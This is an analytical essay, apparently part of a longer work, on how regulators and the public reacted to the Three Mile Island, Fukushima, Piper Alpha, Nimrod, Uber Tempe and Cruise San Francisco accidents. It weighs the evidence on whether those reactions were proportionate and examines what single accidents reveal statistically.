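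American plants have become safer by most available measures. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level and that unplanned shutdowns fell almost tenfold. These figures start six years after the accident, and companies also had commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns, so they cannot show how much of the improvement the reforms caused.

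The absence of another meltdown at a large American power reactor since Three Mile Island suggests that the rate of meltdowns has fallen, but does not establish it. These reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years before the accident and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If meltdowns happen at random and at a constant rate, there is a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, chance that the wait for the second is at least ten times as long as the wait for the first. The better reason to credit the reforms is that they corrected specific faults, such as missing gauges and ignored warnings, that had turned a stuck valve into a meltdown.

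### Whether the reaction stopped nuclear building

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. If they are right, the reaction to the accident did far more harm than the meltdown.

Construction costs provide some support. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports their finding that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost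 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes this to new requirements that forced builders to redesign and redo work on half-built plants.

However, costs were already climbing steeply. The Cato Institute notes that among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, costs rose by 190 per cent. A trend that steep could by itself have made the later plants much more expensive. Regulation was also tightening, with the number of federal guides on reactor design and construction rising from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, places the shift from falling to rising costs in the late 1960s and 1970s.

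In a more detailed study, *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found several causes for the rising cost of one standard plant design. Indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the accident did slow construction. But interviews with workers from the period indicated that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. For the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, the study attributed about 30 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety oversight interfering with work on site.

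All these are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object to this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, and also accuse Lovering and her co-authors of using data selectively. Interest rates peaked near 20 per cent around 1980, so each year of delay was very expensive, whether the cause was a regulator or a utility that no longer needed the power.

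The record of reactor orders is stronger evidence against blaming the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, point out that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before the accident. Electricity demand grew by 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 per cent after the oil shocks. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30 and 41 per cent more.

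Orders began to collapse in 1974, so the 1979 accident can't have caused the collapse, though it could have prevented a recovery. It certainly delayed plants already under construction, and it probably contributed to the cancellation of some. But utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order more in the early 1980s. By the time they might have, the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 had hardened opinion again. An ABC News–Washington Post poll that May found 78 per cent of Americans opposed to building more nuclear plants. The figure of 2.3 million deaths is therefore an estimate of how many a much larger nuclear fleet might have prevented, and only a small part of it can fairly be attributed to the reaction to Three Mile Island.

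### Shutting down Japan's reactors

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident is a better test of the harm a reaction can do, because it took working reactors out of service. An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japan then shut down all its reactors, and none ran for almost two years from September 2013. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

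Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Neidell and his co-authors used these regional differences to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that together had 28 per cent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

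They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. For the accident, they counted 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation, and a projection of radiation deaths also cited in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) adds about 130 from cancer. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the 1,280 shutdown deaths estimated for the cities, so the conclusion depends on extending that estimate to the rest of the country. However, the evacuation was also a response to the accident, and if its deaths are attributed to the reaction, the case against the reaction becomes much stronger.

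In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that government energy-saving campaigns reduced electricity use more than prices did, and that the additional deaths came mainly on very hot days, when people went without air conditioning. Their findings challenge the explanation based on prices but support the broader claim that the power shortage killed people. Neither estimate includes deaths from the additional air pollution.

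The comparison should count only the future accidents that the shutdown prevented, because closing reactors in 2012 could not undo the 2011 accident. To prevent as many deaths as it caused on the national estimate, the shutdown would have had to avert more than 1,100 deaths a year. That is nearly the toll of one Fukushima accident every year, and nobody had grounds to expect accidents that often. Closing the plants for some months to check each one's tsunami defences would have been much easier to justify than closing them for several years. The calculation leaves out the contaminated land and the more than 150,000 people who left their homes, but those losses would have to be very large to reverse the result.

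### Piper Alpha and the operator's argument

On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump stopped on Piper Alpha, a platform that the American company Occidental ran about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The night crew started a second pump, not knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. Gas escaped and exploded. The explosion broke through walls that could resist fire but not a blast. The firefighting pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual start while divers were working nearby. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire through connected pipelines. The gas pipelines then burst, and most of the men died while waiting in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land.

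Piper Alpha, like Three Mile Island, had a warning before the accident. A worker died on the platform in September 1987, and the investigation found faults in shift handovers and in the written permit system for maintenance. A government inspector who visited in June 1988 to follow this up found nothing seriously wrong. The public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

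The rules themselves encouraged superficial inspection. Since the early 1970s, British regulations had prescribed equipment in detail, including firefighting systems and lifeboats, and inspectors checked that platforms had it. A platform could pass every check without anyone asking what would happen if an explosion destroyed the control room and fire then cut off the lifeboats. An operator that identified a danger the regulations did not mention had no duty under them to address it.

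The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required each operator to prepare a safety case that identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risk, and showed that the operator had reduced it as far as was reasonably practicable. In British law, this means adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator also had to show that its management system worked and that people could survive in a refuge long enough to escape. From November 1995, no platform could operate unless its safety case had been accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had replaced the Department of Energy as the offshore safety regulator.

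Cullen could recommend such a change because his inquiry had time to find out why the old rules had failed. It opened in January 1989, heard evidence on 180 days and reported in November 1990. A faster inquiry might have examined only the missing valve and recommended a rule about valves. Cullen also examined the permits, the inspections and the regulator, then spent months hearing experts on what should replace the existing system. He had existing models to draw on, since British chemical plants had been submitting similar safety reports since the mid-1980s and Norway already required risk assessments for new platforms. The government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations.

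The government ordered the obvious repair within about a year of the disaster. In 1989 it required operators to fit emergency valves that could cut off the pipelines connected to a platform, which addressed the failure that had made the fire so deadly. It changed the form of the law later, when the evidence was complete.

The results are encouraging but hard to attribute to the regulations. The number of larger oil and gas leaks reported to the HSE fell by well over half between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, and no British platform has had a comparable disaster. But consistent records of leaks began only in October 1992, so the decline can't be compared with a trend from before the disaster. Operators had also spent heavily on safety before the regulations came in. An HSE inspection programme that ended in 2007 covered about 100 installations and found that many operators were not maintaining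 safety-critical equipment properly, although the HSE had accepted safety cases from all of them.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Operators write their own safety cases, so they can write them to reach the answer they want. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. The design fault was decades old, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have revealed it.

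Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, explained in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) why it had not. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting its safety. BAE presented the case as finished without telling the ministry that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The entry for the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began rated the danger as improbable, based on factual errors.

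Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in 2011, arguing that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety, and that anyone told to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This objection also applies to the safety cases that AI companies have begun to write.

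The Nimrod's long record misled its engineers, and an accurate base rate can't correct that kind of mistake. Thirty years without this kind of fire showed that such fires were rare, but not that the design was sound. A single leak in the wrong place was enough to cause one, and anyone who had traced where the fuel could run might have seen the danger before an accident.

### When disasters lead to lasting reform

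*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by the historian Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, compares how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The book finds no standard sequence. Some crises changed little, some led to symbolic gestures or reshuffled agencies, and others brought new kinds of regulation. The outcome depended less on the amount of damage than on how people explained the event, what alternatives experts had already developed, and which institutions had the power to act. Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha both fit this account, because in each case a respected inquiry established an explanation that the industry mostly accepted, and much of the remedy already existed.

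The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows how symbolic and lasting changes can follow from the same event. Within a month of the explosion on the rig, the US interior secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which both collected oil revenue and regulated safety. The usual explanation for the agency's weak oversight was that collecting revenue had compromised its safety work. Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation, argued in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that the agency had already kept the two functions largely apart, and that its weak oversight was due more to political and public demand for oil. If so, the break-up responded to public anger without addressing the main cause. In October 2010, the government also made safety management systems compulsory for offshore operators, under a rule it had proposed the year before the spill.

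Carrigan and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese describe the general problem in *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012). After a disaster, people tend to assume that regulators failed and that stricter rules or a new agency would have prevented it. But if a sensible regulator allows some risk, accidents will occasionally happen, just as a careful driver will occasionally crash. To tell bad regulation from bad luck, investigators have to look at places where the same rules applied and nothing went wrong, which few inquiries do.

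No one has established how often governments misdiagnose a disaster. Researchers mostly study famous cases, and a reform can look well aimed only because nothing has tested it since. Misdiagnosis seems more likely when officials choose the remedy before anyone has investigated, as they did after Flight 800 and Deepwater Horizon. One chapter of *Policy Shock* therefore compares temporary commissions, such as Kemeny's, with permanent bodies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board. A permanent board has trained investigators ready on the day of the accident and can still check years later whether anyone carried out its recommendations.

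## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Cars killed 11 pedestrians in and around Phoenix that week, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week*, but Herzberg's death was the one that made national news.

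The National Transportation Safety Board spent 20 months investigating. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Uber had fitted a Volvo with an automated driving system that used cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

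| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
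| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The system detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, early enough to stop. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, it predicted that she would continue along the traffic lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. As a result, for about four seconds the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

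Uber had also restricted the brakes. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the system waited one second for the operator to act or the hazard to disappear. If it could then no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Even if the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take hold, braking that hard would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 20.

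The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a track with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle.

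The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

### Suspensions, a poll and a failed bill

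Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day. On 26 March, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's testing in the state. *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) reports that Uber ended its Arizona programme on 23 May and dismissed 300 test drivers. Uber resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. The unit had been losing large sums, so the crash was at most one reason for the sale.

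Arizona acted within eight days, but only against Uber, and did not change its rules. In late 2019 the NTSB noted that any other developer could still test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more slowly but addressed the cause. In July 2018 it issued guidance, which officials said the crash had strongly influenced, asking developers how they would keep operators attentive. For testing above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the front or extra training. It was voluntary, though all six developers testing in the state applied for permits. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018), a survey of national policies, found that most governments were similarly reluctant to impose binding rules.

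Public fear rose quickly. In AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (May 2018), 73 per cent of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 per cent in late 2017. Among millennials the share rose from 49 to 64 per cent. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely move the overall figure by more than about 4 points. However, the poll cannot isolate the effect of Herzberg's death, because AAA conducted it in April, after a second widely reported crash. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) notes that a Tesla on Autopilot had also been in a fatal crash in March.

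The new figure was also lower than the 78 per cent that AAA had found in early 2017, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). By 2022 it had fallen to 55 per cent. That fits the idea that fear fades as people forget, though they had also had four more years to get used to the technology.

The crash happened during a debate in Washington over the AV START Act, a Senate bill to speed the introduction of self-driving cars. The bill would have overridden state safety rules for these vehicles. It would also have raised the number of cars exempt from traditional federal standards from 2,500 to 80,000 a year, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. A Senate committee approved the bill in October 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Its lead sponsor, John Thune, declared it dead in December 2018.

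Five Democratic senators set out their objections to the bill on 14 March 2018, four days before Herzberg died, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Udall (2018). They complained that the bill would override state rules indefinitely, even if federal regulators never wrote their own, and that it lacked protections for privacy and against hacking. All five still objected in December. Dodge (2018), in *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*, lists the unresolved issues as privacy, safety and the overriding of state law.

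The magazine Reason argued that the crash had made cautious senators warier and amplified the critics' safety concerns. There is some support for this in the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration of AV START* (2018), which reports that on 19 March a coalition asked the Senate to wait until the NTSB had finished its investigations. But Thune cited the same crash as a reason for Congress to act. By December, Republicans were offering a clause that required cars to detect and respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but this did not win over the bill's opponents. Supporters' last hope was to attach the bill to a spending measure, but the Senate passed that measure without it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). The crash probably used up time that the sponsors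 needed, but the bill might well have failed anyway.

The bill's failure left the states free to regulate, but in June 2019, 21 of them had no rules on testing. The bill would also have had manufacturers submit safety reports to the federal government. In November 2019, the NTSB recommended requiring such reports from anyone testing on public roads and having regulators evaluate them. By then, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California.

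### What one death reveals

In the first weeks after the crash, people had little evidence about the safety of Uber's cars beyond one death and a rough mileage. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) put the total at about 3 million miles. Uber's announcements support this figure. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that the fleet passed 1 million miles about a year after rides began in Pittsburgh in autumn 2016. Streetsblog USA (2018) reported that the fleet was adding another million every 100 days. At that rate, it would have reached just under 3 million by the time of the crash.

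In 2016, American roads had 1.16 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Uber's 3 million miles would produce 0.035 deaths on average. If Uber's cars were as safe as ordinary drivers, the chance of at least one death was therefore 1 − exp(−0.035), or about 3.4 per cent (4.5 per cent if the true mileage was 4 million). The chance that the cars were that safe is a separate figure, which also depends on what one believed about their safety before the crash.

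Suppose that someone had expected Uber's cars to match human drivers. The Bayesian update described earlier, (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*), shows how far one death in 3 million miles (*t*) should have moved them. Here *a* and *b* are the deaths and miles that the expectation was worth as evidence, so the effect depends on how firm it was:

- If it was worth 100 million miles of evidence, *a* is 1.16. The new estimate is 2.16 deaths in 103 million miles, or 2.1 per 100 million, which is 1.8 times the human rate.
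- If it was worth 10 million miles, *a* is 0.116. The new estimate is 1.116 deaths in 13 million miles, or 8.6 per 100 million, which is 7.4 times the human rate.

By March 2018, Uber's test cars had driven only 3 million miles, and no regulator had evaluated their system. It was therefore reasonable for people to lose much of their confidence in the cars after a single death.

The same calculation exaggerates the case against self-driving cars in general, because people looked at Uber's mileage only after Uber had the crash, and would have used another company's mileage if its car had killed someone. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 5 million miles by February (Waymo 2018). Over the two companies' combined 8 million miles, the chance of at least one death at the human rate is about 9 per cent, and other developers' miles would raise it. Pooling the miles also lowers the updated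 estimates, to 1.7 times the human rate starting from the firmer expectation and 5.3 times starting from the weaker one.

The choice of mileage matters even more when deaths are simply divided by miles. One death in 3 million miles is 29 times the human rate, and one in 8 million is 11 times. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), NASA engineer Brian Smith calculated that the rate would have been some 200 times the human one if the crash had happened in California, where driverless cars had covered about 485,000 miles in 2017. He argued that one death is too few to give a reliable rate.

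None of these comparisons is quite fair. The human figure includes motorways, while Uber tested in Tempe on ordinary roads. Uber's cars also had operators to correct their mistakes, so the mileage measured the safety of the car and operator together, and the software alone could have been much less safe.

### What the investigators found

Uber tested software that made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its incident count did not reveal this flaw. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and no Uber car hit a person. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalking pedestrians on the job, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters.

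The rest of Uber's Volvo fleet ran the same system and had the same faults. The NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture" for letting the cars onto the road with so little protection. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no safety plan and no manager working solely on safety. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras facing the operators, although occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. There had been a warning before the crash, as there had been before the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Piper Alpha.

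The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023. *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes* (King, 2023) notes that Uber was not held criminally responsible. In the experiments on blame, by contrast, participants held the company mainly responsible.

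By the time testing resumed, Uber had changed the software to account for jaywalking, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. A company's simulation of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence of how its cars will handle other situations. But because of the changes, any death rate calculated from the first 3 million miles applied to a system Uber no longer used.

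Most of these faults were specific to Uber, although people tend to generalise from one machine to others. Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber's cars had been failing more often than its competitors' for over a year. The most widely applicable finding was that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Any developer that relied on one person per car without checking their attention ran a similar risk. Regulators could have asked every company about this in 2018, without waiting for enough miles to calculate a reliable death rate.

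## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, the robotaxi had nobody inside. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

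Cruise was already on bad terms with the city. Its cars had blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) by Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars. The city had asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid rides, to set safety requirements before it allowed more robotaxis (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). In August the commission voted to expand the service anyway, which gave robotaxis full access to the city (Automotive Fleet, *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco*, 2023). A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the car's passenger was injured. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the safety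 of driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

### Why the car moved again

Most of what is publicly known about the October crash comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and published (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed what the car did.

Just before 9.30 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a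 pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, which hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph. It ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again with her underneath.

The software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit, which it estimated from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its digital map had the lane's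 edge wrong, so it drove on to look for a place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped after 20 feet only because her body was holding back a wheel and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken part and no software malfunction. The car had followed its design, so the rest of the fleet had the same flaw. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian simply by waiting after the collision for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted cars to clear the road quickly because of the criticism over blocked streets. If this guess is right, public anger about a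 common nuisance contributed to a rarer and much worse failure.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect, and would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop, but she was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi's, would also have been slightly too late, because reacting to something unexpected at night takes at least 2 seconds, so stopping would have taken at least 3.1 seconds in total.

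A computer can react faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun to brake at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which gave it about two seconds to react after the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had responded to the Nissan hitting her.

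### What officials were shown

By 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out that the car had dragged the woman and had posted this on an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew before the company's first meetings with regulators. But early news reports had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise's executives were focused on correcting them. They showed reporters a video that left out the dragging. Even after press staff knew that the car had not stopped immediately, they kept saying that it had.

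Cruise met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and then the DMV on 3 October. It planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue", yet nobody from Cruise described the dragging at the NHTSA or DMV meeting.

According to its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and learned of the rest from another agency. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full video, though with a poor internet connection. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the matter from computer records, but thought Cruise had probably played the full video and the officials had probably been unable to see the end. When city officials watched the same video that afternoon without interruptions,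 they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

*Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October. The DMV asked for the footage on 10 October and received the full video on 13 October. Three days later, DMV officials and the highway patrol accused Cruise of misleading them. The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October.

### Danger or withheld information

The California DMV gave two reasons in its order. The cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information. The suspension had no set end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

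The danger justified a pause. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". But the flaw was dangerous despite that record, and fixing it did not take long. By 2 November, Cruise had recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car still.

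Withholding information probably did more than the danger itself to make the response so severe. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it ordered an "immediate" suspension, a long wait if the danger alone was decisive. On 23 October, a political consultant warned Cruise that the DMV was considering revoking the company's permit because the department did not believe it had seen the full video. After the fire engine crash in August, which involved no such dispute, the DMV had asked only for a smaller fleet. The comparison is loose because the October injuries were worse and the software flaw was more alarming.

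Koopman also thinks the communication failure, rather than the crash, was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Its view is weaker evidence than it seems, because its clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and the safety of the cars was outside its remit. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

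The harsh punishment for Cruise's silence was reasonable. An accident has signal value for a regulator only if the regulator knows what happened, and much of that information comes from the company. After Cruise left out the worst part of its worst crash, officials had reason to doubt everything else it told them, including figures that made its cars look safe. Cruise later amended four other crash reports to add missing details.

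The DMV suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep its permits, and Waymo was expanding into more cities when GM gave up on robotaxis, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. The San Francisco City Attorney responded to the suspension by again calling on the CPUC to reverse the expansion of self-driving cars in general. The DMV's narrower response suited the evidence better, because both the collision software and the silence were specific to Cruise. California did not revise its rules for the whole industry until 2026.

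### Penalties and closure

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), GM had largely let Cruise run itself until then, but now replaced nearly all of its management.

Cruise's fines were small. It paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In September 2024 it agreed to pay another $1.5 million because its first two written reports to NHTSA, the federal regulator, had omitted the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its safety.

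In November 2024, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that the company admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Cruise behaved inconsistently, sending the federal regulator the full video on the same day as the false report.

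These penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), so the fines cannot explain why it closed the business. When GM (2024) announced its exit on 10 December, it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and did not mention the crash. Cruise was losing money, and GM might have given up on it even without the crash. But the suspension had halted Cruise's expansion while Waymo grew, so the crash probably worsened both problems GM cited.

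### Would a careful driver have done better?

Cruise claimed that its cars crashed far less often than human ride-hail drivers, and they had driven more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. Neither point is much help in judging the danger that the crash exposed. A collision rate counts a scraped bumper and a crushed pedestrian equally, and it does not measure what a car does after it hits someone. Five million miles is also too few to show how often such injuries happen. By the method used earlier for Autopilot, one serious pedestrian injury in that distance is consistent with a rate of anywhere from 0.5 to 111 per 100 million miles.

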